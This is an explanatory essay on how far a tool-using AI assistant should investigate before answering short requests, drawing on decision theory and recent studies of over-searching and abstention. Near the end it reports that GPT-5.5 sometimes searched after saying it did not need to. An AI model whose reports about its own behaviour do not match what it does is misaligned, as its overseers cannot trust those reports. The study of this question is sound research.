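# How much an AI assistant should investigate before answering a simple request

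## What is an assistant doing when it investigates, and what makes a request simple?

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of text. The best-known assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three can also use tools to search the web, open a user's files, read a calendar or send an email. An assistant with tools therefore has to decide how much to investigate before it answers, even when the request is very short. Investigating further can make the answer more accurate, but it also takes time, costs money, may expose private information and sometimes changes things the user never mentioned.

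### The tool loop

Suppose a user types "When does my meeting with Priya start tomorrow?" An application sends the model the question, a list of available tools and the input format each tool expects. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model can only write a structured request, here something like "calendar, tomorrow, Priya". Other software searches the calendar and returns the result as text. The model reads that text along with everything that came before it, then either answers or requests another call. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the same cycle as planning, acting, observing and adjusting, and reserves the word "agent" for a model that directs the cycle itself instead of following a fixed script.

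Each use of something outside the model is a tool call. A lookup is a tool call that gets information, rather than one that carries out the task, such as sending Priya an invitation. OpenAI uses this distinction in one of ChatGPT's permission levels, which lets the assistant read from a user's account without asking but makes it ask before changing anything (*Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*). The assistant's investigation is all the lookups and reasoning that come before its answer.

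The loop does not fix the number of rounds. When Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, it sets a cap, but below that cap the model decides after each result whether to search again. The model's stopping rule is the rule it uses to decide when it has looked enough.

Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and developers usually bill by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives three-quarters of an English word as a token's rough size, so "What is the capital of Australia?" is about eight tokens and a web page of 3,000 words is about 4,000. Many models also write out reasoning that the user never sees. OpenAI bills this reasoning as output, so the charge for a one-word answer can cover much more text than the answer itself.

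Everything the model takes into account must fit in its context window, which holds the conversation, the tool descriptions, every tool result and the answer in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of a million tokens for recent Claude models, which a few searches will not fill. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, so many irrelevant results may do some harm even when there is room for them.

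An investigation also reaches outside the conversation, and its footprint is everything it reads, sends out, changes or leaves behind. A web search, for instance, sends the search terms to someone else's server. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also use what it found in a user's mail or files to word a later web search and, if the user has switched memory on, may keep relevant details for future conversations. An assistant that reads Priya's invitation and then searches the web for the venue leaves a larger footprint than its one-line answer suggests.

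### Four moves

An assistant can respond to any request in four ways. It can answer from what it knows, look something up, ask the user, or answer on a stated assumption that the user can correct. It can also combine these. If a user asks when they are meeting Priya, the assistant might check the calendar, find meetings with two people called Priya, give the time of the likelier one, and mention the other.

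Studies of models without tools consider fewer options. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) has models choose between answering, asking for clarification and abstaining. One of its prompts tells the model to ask about an ambiguous question only if it can reliably answer at least two plausible readings and the answers differ. If it can reliably answer only one reading, it should give that answer, and if it has no reliable answer to any, it should abstain. In that last case, an assistant that can search should normally look for the answer, and say "I don't know" only if the search fails and the user cannot help either.

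OpenAI has for some time supported answering on a stated assumption. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, reproduces a passage from an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Trivial questions waste the user's time, so the assistant should typically attempt the task and mention what further information would help. The exceptions are when a request is too unclear or difficult to attempt, or when a mistake would do too much harm, such as sending an ex a text message meant for the user's spouse.

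How much an assistant should investigate depends largely on where it can find the missing information. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that a model can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. This is a useful starting point, but some facts can be found either way. For example, a user knows which tablets they take, and an email from the pharmacy may list them too.

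### Three senses of "simple"

People call a request simple because it is short, because it is easy to answer, or because little depends on the answer. These properties often occur together, but a request's length is still a bad guide to how much work it needs, as four short requests show.

| Request | Easy to answer? | Low in stakes? |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | Yes, from memory | Nearly always |
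| "Who runs the company that made my phone?" | Yes, with a current source and the name of the maker | Usually |
| "Can I take ibuprofen with my other tablets?" | No, the names of the tablets are missing | No |
| "When does my meeting with Priya start tomorrow?" | Only with access to the calendar | Depends on the meeting |

An assistant asked for the capital of Australia can answer "Canberra" from memory. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the capital of France as its example of an easy task that most models can do reliably without a tool. Anthropic likewise tells developers that general-knowledge questions do not need one. Yet *EffGen* (2026), which presents a system for running agents on small language models, lists the Australian question as requiring a web search and notes that people commonly say Sydney. The search may be sensible for a very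 small model, but a large one does not need it, because the search could not have improved its answer.

"Easy", in other words, describes a request together with a particular assistant. Sun and colleagues break the matter into three questions that a model would have to answer about itself:

- Can it compute this? Multiplying 235 by 48 is within reach of most models, while multiplication in the trillions is not.
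- Does it know this? Their hard cases are invented people and events, which no training data could contain.
- Can it execute this reliably? A model can check whether two meetings overlap, but finding a free slot across ten or more calls for so many steps that errors creep in.

The hard versions can all be short, and a model's memory can fail even on ordinary questions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on everyday knowledge in several languages. The open model Aya-32B got 67% of the English questions right and Apertus-70B got 63%, and accuracy was generally lower on more contemporary questions. Neither model is near the commercial frontier, so that pattern matters more here than the percentages.

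A tool can make a hard question easy. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduces a set of short factual questions for testing what models know without help. It reports near-perfect scores when models can use tools, and concludes that the test is good only for measuring memory. The result also means that a modest lookup is often enough for an assistant to correctly answer a question it would get wrong from memory.

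For years, an assistant could answer the question about the phone from memory. Then Apple (2026) announced in April that John Ternus would succeed Tim Cook, chief executive since 2011, on 1 September. Ternus took over that day, as the Associated Press reported in *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). The training data of Claude Fable 5 ends in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so from memory that model would name Cook. That answer became wrong on 1 September, and nothing in the model would mark the change. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on the day of the handover with data up to June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Its data could include the announcement, but only as a future event. To answer correctly from memory, it would need to recall the announcement, know today's date and assume that the handover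 went ahead as planned, which one search would confirm.

The user also hasn't said who made the phone, and a news search won't reveal that. The conversation or the device may. If not, the assistant can briefly state its assumption. "If you have an iPhone, that is John Ternus" answers most of the question and shows the user what to correct.

Whether ibuprofen is safe for the user depends on what other tablets they take, so a model could recite general facts about the drug, or read about it on the web for an hour, and still not have an answer. The assistant can ask the user, or it can search their mail for prescriptions, which might work but would be much more intrusive. Guessing is a poor option because a wrong "yes" could injure someone.

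The time of Priya's meeting is not in the assistant's training data, so the assistant cannot answer without access to the calendar. With access, it may need only one lookup. Whether it should also search the mail for a late change of time depends on what the user stands to lose, and the assistant cannot tell from the wording of the request whether the meeting is a coffee or a job interview. The second lookup is worthwhile only if it has enough value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to be with a piece of information than without it.

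### Too little and too much

An assistant can fail in two opposite directions. One is the missed lookup, where it skips a check that would have improved the answer enough to be worth doing. The usual result is a confident wrong answer from memory. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested several models on 39 short questions from specialist fields, such as how many goals the footballer Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. In a single run, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted every question and got four wrong, or about 10%. That is a good score, but a user would have had no "I don't know" to warn them about those four answers.

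The opposite failure is a long search for something trivial. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small experimental model for Tamil, one intermediate version of which called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none. It answered the greeting "hi" with a Wikipedia search. Large commercial assistants shouldn't be judged by that model, but they have a subtler form of the same problem. In a lesson on Claude's effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks and how often it calls tools, Anthropic warns that when the setting is too high, the model may reach a correct answer, keep checking it and then abandon it.

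Neither failure could arise in this form while chatbots had no tools to search with. An early research system, *ReAct* (2022), let a language model alternate between reasoning and querying Wikipedia, and on question answering and fact checking it did best when it could combine what the model already knew with what it retrieved. Commercial assistants then gained access to the web and, later, to the user's own accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) record that on 12 August 2025 ChatGPT began to consult Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts by itself when relevant, for paying users who had connected them. Users had previously selected such sources by hand, so this change matters most here because it moved the decision to look from the user to the model. Five weeks later OpenAI gave users a switch for thinking time, because some had complained that answers took too long. In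 January 2026 Google added a feature, off by default, that lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes waiting in a queue at a tyre shop while Gemini found the family car's licence plate in a photograph. By the end of August 2026 ChatGPT users could connect several Google accounts at once and, on recent Macs, let the assistant search their text messages. A chatbot asked about Priya in 2022 could only have replied that it had no way of knowing, whereas its successor may have two calendars, two inboxes and years of messages to search, with no obvious point at which to stop.

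## When is one more lookup worth its cost?

An assistant should make another lookup if it expects the result to improve its answer by more than the lookup costs. This rule comes from decision theory. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard imagined a construction firm bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked how much the firm should pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance. It should pay at most the difference between its expected profit with that knowledge and its expected profit without it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces this definition of information's value to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

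### The value of a lookup

To value a lookup this way, an assistant has to imagine each result it might get. For each one, it works out the best answer it could then give and how good that answer would be. It averages these figures, giving likelier results more weight, and subtracts the worth of the best answer it could give now:

value of a lookup = Σ P(r) × max EU(a | r) − max EU(a)

r is a possible result, and P(r) is its probability. a is a possible answer, which can be "I don't know". EU is expected utility, the average worth of an answer over all the ways the world might be, and "max" means choosing the answer with the highest EU.

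A lookup can be very informative and still be worth nothing if every possible result would leave the same answer on top. Both halves of the formula then describe that one answer, and its worth averaged over all the results equals its worth now, so the difference is zero. For example, a search for the capital of Australia might turn up Canberra's population, its founding date and a map, but the assistant would still say "Canberra". *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows mathematically that the expected drop in uncertainty equals the value for the decision under one scoring rule, log loss, but not in general.

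Pettigrew concludes that someone who cares only about a particular decision can run out of reasons to inquire, while someone who cares about accuracy for its own sake almost never does, because more evidence would nearly always improve their beliefs a little. An assistant that treats every small gain in confidence as worthwhile will keep checking for the same reason.

If a lookup is free, the formula never gives a negative number. Pettigrew explains the proof and gives a case that seems to contradict it. Someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go out, but it is windy and the true information has left them worse off by 2. Before they knew what they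 would learn, though, finding out whether it was raining was worth about 1.3 on average, because it would gain them 6 in sun, lose them 2 in wind and change nothing in rain.

The proof assumes that people give new information its proper weight, but language models don't always do so. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to teach models when to stop gathering information, warns that extra text can lead a model to focus on something irrelevant. Even a free lookup can therefore make a model's answer worse.

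### A worked example

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −4 and "I don't know" 0. If the assistant's memory is right 90% of the time, answering from memory is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.50 on average, which is better than saying "I don't know". One lookup raises accuracy to 98%, and a second, using another source, raises it to 98.5%. Each lookup takes time and money worth 0.05 on the same scale.

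| Step | Accuracy | Worth of the answer | Gain from this step | Cost of this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 90% | 0.50 | | |
| Make one lookup | 98% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Check a second source | 98.5% | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The assistant should look once and then answer, because the first lookup adds eight percentage points of accuracy and the second adds only half a point. At these stakes, each point is worth 0.05, because in one case out of a hundred it turns a loss of 4 into a gain of 1. Each lookup also subtracts 0.05, so it has to add more than one point to be worth making.

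The second source adds little, partly because few errors remain and partly because it may repeat the first. Pettigrew compares this kind of double-checking to pulling the handle of a locked door twice. The second pull will almost certainly have the same result, so it is worth the effort only if the stakes are very high or the effort is very small. Checking a second news site is similar if both sites rewrote the same press release.

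The assistant can also sometimes rule out another lookup without knowing anything about the second source, because no lookup can be worth more than perfect information. *ECE 307*, a set of course notes for engineering students, teaches this bound. After the first lookup, the answer is worth 0.90 and a certain answer would be worth 1, so further lookups could add at most 0.10. If another lookup cost more than that, the assistant could stop.

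A lookup can be worthwhile even if it doesn't find the right answer. In this example, ten of every hundred answers from memory are wrong. If lookups exposed eight of those errors without correcting them, the assistant could say "I don't know" in those cases, which would gain 0.32.

Suppose instead that memory is right 97% of the time and the penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.1, as it might be if the user idly wonders who played a minor part in an old film. Answering from memory is then worth 0.967. A lookup that raises accuracy to 98% makes the answer worth 0.978, a gain of 0.011, which is less than the 0.05 deducted for the lookup. Neither change alone would make the lookup a net loss. With memory at 97% and the penalty still at 4, the lookup would break even, and with memory at 90% and the penalty at 0.1, it would gain 0.088 and be worth making. An assistant that considers only its confidence,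 or only the stakes, will therefore sometimes choose wrongly.

### Stopping at good enough

A few years before Howard calculated the value of a single piece of information, Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, asked how long a shopper should keep comparing prices. In his simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. The lowest price a shopper can expect to find is $2.50 after visiting one seller, $2.25 after two, $2.125 after three and $2.0625 after four, so each extra visit is expected to save half as much as the one before. Stigler's rule is to search until the cost of another visit equals its expected saving.

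If each visit costs 10 cents, a shopper who has to fix the number of visits in advance should visit three sellers. A shopper who can decide after each visit should keep going until they find the $2 price. While they have seen only $3, another visit saves 50 cents on average, and once they have seen $2 they have nothing more to gain. Including the cost of visits, the first plan averages about $2.43 and the second $2.20. An assistant told to run three searches for every question is like the shopper who fixes the number in advance.

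Stigler also noted that a search is worth more to a buyer who will buy again, provided the cheap sellers stay cheap. Similarly, an assistant that can remember which phone a user owns may need to look that up only once, and can use the answer for many later questions.

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon was more doubtful that anyone could work out the best amount of searching. In the 1950s he argued that people usually lack the knowledge and computing power to find the best option, so they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. He called this satisficing. An assistant could satisfice by ending its search once it is, say, 95% confident.

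That rule is easy to apply, but somebody has to choose the confidence threshold, and the right threshold depends on the stakes. For a flawless source with a lookup cost of 0.05, consulting it stops being worthwhile at 99% confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, and at about 95.5% when the penalty is 0.1. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply Howard's idea to the questions a model asks users. They too criticise fixed confidence thresholds, because these need retuning for each task. The rule also requires the assistant to know how confident it should be, and Liu and colleagues note that models without special training struggle to predict their own chance of success.

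### Looking more than one step ahead

The analysis so far treats each lookup as if it were the last, which goes wrong when two lookups are useful only together. Suppose a user asks "Which plumber gave me the lower quote?" and the quotes are in separate emails. The assistant has an even chance of guessing right, and at the original stakes a guess is worth −1.50, so its best answer is "I don't know", worth 0. Reading either quote alone tells it little about which is lower. Unless that lookup raises its confidence above 80%, where answering becomes better than "I don't know", it gains nothing and costs 0.05. An assistant following a one-step rule therefore reads neither email, although reading both would cost 0.10 and produce an answer worth 0.90, if it were right 98% of the time.

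Computer scientists met this problem in game-playing programs, which have to choose which moves to analyze and when to stop. The study of such choices is called metareasoning. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald valued each step of a program's search as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption is untenable in general, but their program still soundly beat a standard search method at Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that the approach works less well for programs that evaluate moves by random sampling. A single sample often has a value of zero when treated as the last, so the program stops too early.

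In theory, the remedy is to value a step together with everything it might lead to. Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the improvement expected from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that a program using this definition stops when no computation has a positive value. But *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence is intractable. Even five possible lookups make 31 combinations, before the assistant considers their order or what each might reveal. The paper adds that some metareasoning can still be better than none.

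For everyday requests, it may be enough for the assistant to judge lookups one at a time, but also consider any small group of lookups that the request obviously calls for, such as both sides of a comparison. Pettigrew adds that a course of dental treatment can be worth starting even though some visits make things worse, provided the patient is confident of finishing it and wouldn't be much worse off if it were interrupted. By the same reasoning, an assistant that needs to compare two plumbers' emails should not open the first if it has only one tool call left.

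### Which lookup to make first

Often several places might hold the answer, and the assistant has to choose the order in which to check them. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a version of this problem. A searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and its own opening fee. She knows how likely each possible prize is in each box. She may open as many boxes as she likes but keeps only the best prize she finds.

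Weitzman gives each box a reservation price. This is the guaranteed prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If there is no delay, the reservation price z is the solution of

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the fee, x is the unknown prize and E means the average. In other words, the fee exactly matches the average amount by which the box would beat z. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when the best prize she has found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

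For a lookup that either finds the answer or fails, the reservation price is z = R − c/p, where R is the worth of the answer, c the cost of the lookup and p the chance that it succeeds. Suppose a user wants a hotel booking number, and finding it is worth 1. It has an 80% chance of being in their mail, which costs 0.05 to search, and a 30% chance of being in a downloads folder, which costs 0.01. The reservation prices are about 0.94 for the mail and 0.97 for the folder, so the assistant should try the folder first even though it will probably fail. Searching in that order costs 0.045 on average, against 0.052 if the assistant starts with the mail. If finding the number were worth only 0.05, the mail's reservation price would be negative, and the assistant should check only the folder.

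In Weitzman's own example, a firm can develop two technologies but would use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the firm should develop omega first, because the search is then worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the firm stops searching, whereas after a poor result from alpha it would still want to try omega.

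Each reservation price takes only a one-step calculation, yet the rule is optimal for the whole search. This holds because the prizes are independent and only the best one counts. The rule therefore doesn't apply to the plumbers' quotes, which the assistant has to combine, or to news sites that copy from one another. Weitzman warned that if opening one box taught Pandora about the others, the best strategy could be very complicated. The rule also requires Pandora to open a box before she can keep its prize. Doval (2017) drops that condition in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* and finds that both the order in which she opens boxes and the point at which she stops can change. An assistant is often in Doval's situation because it can answer from memory without checking.

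### The cost of deciding

Deciding whether to look something up also takes effort. If an assistant must assess whether each lookup is worthwhile, it seems that it should also assess whether making that assessment is worthwhile, and so on without end. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) reviews two replies to this regress. One weakens the standard, so that a thinker with limited abilities need not do everything a perfect one would. The other judges behaviour indirectly, by whether the deliberation behind it was rational.

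In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian judge an agent's whole program by whether it is the best one for the machine it runs on and the tasks it faces, so nobody has to justify each decision separately. This approach suits software because developers can do the lengthy reasoning once, when they write or train the default, and give the assistant a rule that is quick to apply.

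Always doing the lookup may be nearly as good as judging perfectly when to do it. Suppose a lookup costs 0.05 and gains 0.40 on half of all requests and nothing on the other half. An assistant that always looks comes out 0.15 ahead per request on average, and one that looks only when it helps comes out 0.175 ahead. Perfect judgement adds only 0.025, so if exercising it costs more than that, the assistant should just look. If a lookup cost 0.20, always looking would gain nothing on average and perfect judgement would gain 0.10, so careful deliberation makes more sense when the lookup costs more.

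### Prices and limits

Time and money fit this theory fairly well. The person who spends them is often the one who gets the better answer, and the amounts can usually just be added up, although *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) points out that even counting time separately requires some assumptions. Privacy and side effects are harder to fit. A developer could assign them penalties too, such as 0.20 for opening the user's mail, or treat them as what philosophers call side constraints, limits that the assistant may not cross for any gain in accuracy.

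One argument for penalties over limits is that almost every lookup, even a web search, involves some exposure, so banning all exposure would mean banning searches. Penalties also let an assistant choose between two permitted lookups. If the calendar and the inbox would both answer the question, a limit that allows both gives no reason to prefer the calendar. Limits also handle small risks poorly. A rule that an assistant must never delete a user's file by accident might forbid even a one-in-a-million chance of deleting one, in which case the assistant can hardly act at all. If the rule allows that chance, someone has decided how much risk is acceptable, which is not very different from setting a penalty.

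In a footnote, Weitzman suggests that one term in his model could stand for the chance that a search causes a "catastrophic accident", which ends the search and wipes out its rewards. But that accident destroys only the searcher's own reward. If an assistant sends a medical record to the wrong person, the harm outlasts the request and may fall on someone who never made one. *Learning to select computations* assumes that computations have no external effects, so it deducts only a penalty for each one. That assumption is reasonable for a program choosing its next move in a game, but plainly false for one that opens people's mail.

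Harm to privacy can't be added up the way seconds can, because two facts that are harmless separately may be revealing together. The harm also depends on what a lookup finds, which the assistant can't know beforehand. A search for a flight time may bring up a diagnosis. And if the assistant estimates both the benefit and the harm of each lookup, its errors won't cancel out, because the lookups it approves will tend to be those whose benefit it has overestimated or whose harm it has underestimated. A firm limit, such as a rule against opening the user's mailbox, keeps the assistant from acting on those errors.

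For most simple requests, prices and limits lead to the same choice, because the assistant can decline to answer. In the worked example, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 4 to 9 doubles the most that any lookup could gain, from 0.50 to 1. Raising it from 9 to 900 adds nothing, because the assistant would already say "I don't know" instead of guessing, so a lookup can gain no more than the value of a right answer. If searching someone's mail without permission does harm worth 2, the assistant should never do it for an answer worth 1, however bad a wrong answer would be. The same applies to the earlier ibuprofen question, because however dangerous a wrong "yes" would be, the assistant can avoid giving one without opening the user's mail.

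The two approaches lead to different actions when failing to answer is itself dangerous. Suppose a phone's owner has collapsed, and a relative uses the phone to ask the assistant which medicines the owner is allergic to. Weighing the value of the answer against the loss of privacy would let the assistant search the owner's mail if the answer were valued highly enough. A fixed limit would prevent the search unless the owner had agreed to it beforehand, and the owner could die as a result. But if apparent urgency is enough to unlock private mail, anyone holding the phone can read it by claiming an emergency.

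On balance, it seems best to set limits on the assistant's actions and have it weigh benefits against drawbacks within them. A limit should concern something the assistant can check before it acts, such as which accounts it may open or whether it may delete anything. Such a limit avoids much of the difficulty with tiny risks. The user can move the limit by giving permission, including for emergencies, but expecting a better answer doesn't entitle the assistant to exceed it. Within the limit, the assistant should still count an action's footprint against it. For example, a user may have given the assistant access to both their calendar and their mail. If the calendar shows when the meeting with Priya starts and nothing suggests that the time has changed, the assistant should leave the mail unopened.

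## Do current models look up too much or too little?

Current models do both. They search for things they already know or that nobody could find, and they guess when a search would have helped. Researchers have mostly measured one error at a time, on different models and questions, so the results are not easy to combine. The newest figures, from October and November 2026, are about guessing. Most of the experiments on searching used older or smaller models, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it goes wrong today.

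### Questions with no answer

The clearest unneeded lookup is a search for something that nobody can find. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable for one of these reasons:

- Nobody knows the answer yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?").
- The question assumes something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?").
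- The question leaves out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

They matched these with answerable questions of similar length and content, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to, so that a model could not separate the two groups by style. Nine models then answered every question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten searches of Wikipedia. The smallest were Hermes3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the others included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and two versions of Qwen3-235B. In these names, 3B and 235B are the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

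Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, models should have abstained, which here includes saying that nobody knows, pointing out the false assumption or asking what the user meant. They did so 54.7% of the time without search and 47.7% of the time with it. Much of the fall comes from Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. Search therefore made most models only slightly less likely to abstain, and the larger problem is that they failed to abstain on about half of these questions whether or not they could search.

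The models did worst when the question left out information needed to answer it. With search, they abstained on only 22% of these questions, though a search can't show, for example, whether a user asking about Georgia means the country or the US state.

To count the cost, Xie and colleagues introduced a measure called Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), the average cost of getting one right response:

TPC = total cost of all responses ÷ number of right responses

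cost of a response = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

The weights reflect typical prices, and a correct abstention counts as a right response. For example, a response that takes one search (500), 2,000 tokens of reading (500) and 100 tokens of writing (100) costs 1,100. If half of such responses are right, the TPC is 2,200.

Search doubled the average TPC, from 382 to 765. Not all of that increase was waste, because search also produced more correct answers. The results for o4-mini are better evidence of waste. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0% while its TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492. Xie and colleagues also varied the number of searches o4-mini could make, from none to 19. The first search greatly improved accuracy on answerable questions, and accuracy peaked at around seven searches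 and then levelled off. Abstention got worse as the limit rose. The extreme case was o4-mini-deep-research, which OpenAI built for long research tasks. Its TPC was 38,900, or 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

Models used much more computation per correct response when they searched worse sources. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with C5, a noisier text collection with Wikipedia pages removed, six models' average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, while their average TPC rose from 733 to 2,607. Xie and colleagues attribute this increase to repeated searching, but TPC also counts the text a model reads, so longer documents would raise it too.

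Part of the problem is that people rarely write pages about what nobody knows. Among the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13–22% gave any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when every relevant document gave such a sign, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. A model that finds no answer to an unanswerable question therefore has little evidence that the answer doesn't exist, rather than that its search missed it.

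Earlier questions in a conversation also matter. GPT-4o-mini received the same final question after up to eight others. When all the earlier questions were answerable, it became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable final question. When none were, abstention held steady or improved slightly. TPC grew with the length of the conversation in every case. Everyday conversations probably consist mostly of answerable questions, the condition in which abstention fell most.

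A better prompt partly fixes this. Telling the six models that they could abstain raised their average abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut TPC from 733 to 555, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Showing them examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4%, and having them first assess whether the question had an answer raised it to 61.5%. Both methods also lowered accuracy by one to two points. Planting ten artificial documents per question as evidence that it had no answer raised abstention to only 53.8%, perhaps because the search tool ranked the documents too low for the models to notice them.

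Whether the simple prompt is worth using depends on how many of the questions people ask have no answer. When half have none, gaining ten points on that half easily outweighs losing 1.5 on the other. If only one in ten were unanswerable, the prompt would produce one more correct abstention per hundred requests but about 1.35 fewer correct answers, so it would be worth using only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than giving a right one. Xie and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from existing tests, not from search logs, so they can't say what the real share is.

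### Questions the model may already know

Most requests do have answers, and for those a lookup is unneeded if the model would have answered just as well without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured this by having seven models answer each question in three ways: without search, with a compulsory search, and with a search only if the model chose it. They counted a search as needed if the model's answer from memory wasn't good enough, and as useful if it improved the answer. They could then compare need and usefulness with what the model chose.

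In the main web test, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms that people had mentioned to ChatGPT. One was "CDA01", a part number for a device that measures electric current. Another model split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims that passed this check. In the table, percentages show how often the model searched, and the last column uses the better of the model's two answers for each term.

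| Model | No search | Always search | Model's choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
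| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, though both would have done best by searching a little over half the time. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT almost always searched. These models seem to follow a fixed pattern rather than decide whether each term needs a search.

The hindsight column is a demanding standard because the better answer in each case is chosen after both are known, so the score reflects luck as well as good judgement. GPT-5.5 ran with some randomness, and the better of two random attempts would beat a single attempt even if the search tool had no effect.

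Always searching is also risky, because a search can make a good answer worse. GPT-OSS-120B did poorly or moderately from memory on 350 of the 500 terms, and requiring it to search improved 154 of those answers. It did well from memory on the other 150 terms, but requiring a search made 48 of those answers worse.

The damage can be much greater on harder questions. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment in which researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu gave models a working search tool but removed every page that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5 fell from solving 44.5% of the questions without tools to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The questions came from BrowseComp, a test that requires many steps of browsing, so we can't infer much about short requests from the size of the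 drop. Still, the models often had the right answer and lost it when a search failed to confirm it. When they did find useful evidence, they used it in their reasoning less than a third of the time.

*The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1,500 questions from five fields, including finance, medicine and the environment, and measured how often they searched when their own knowledge would have been enough. The rate ranged from 24.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 52.9% for Llama 3.1-70B, with GPT-4o at 32.5%. Wording was one cause, since a phrase about time or an expression of doubt could trigger a search for a fact that never changes. Needless searches can also introduce errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted 28.0% of the misleading material it retrieved, and Llama 3.1-70B adopted 67.7%.

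Newer models have replaced most of these, and the short paper gives little detail on how Guo and colleagues decided that a model already knew enough, so its rates are rough. The triggers are more interesting, because they are features of the question's wording and have little to do with what the model knows. The researchers also tried several remedies. Training Qwen2.5-72B on pairs of answers with and without search cut its rate of needless searches from 47.3% to about 40%.

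Wu and colleagues tried asking models whether they needed help, using several wordings. The replies didn't reliably match what the models then did, or what would have improved their answers. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes searched after replying that it didn't need to.

Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a model needs a search. It uses the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers the model computes while reading a question, and reads the last of these before the answer begins. For most of the six open models, the classifier predicted the actual need for a search more accurately than the model's own report did. The researchers could not test it on GPT-5.5 because OpenAI does not release that model's hidden states.

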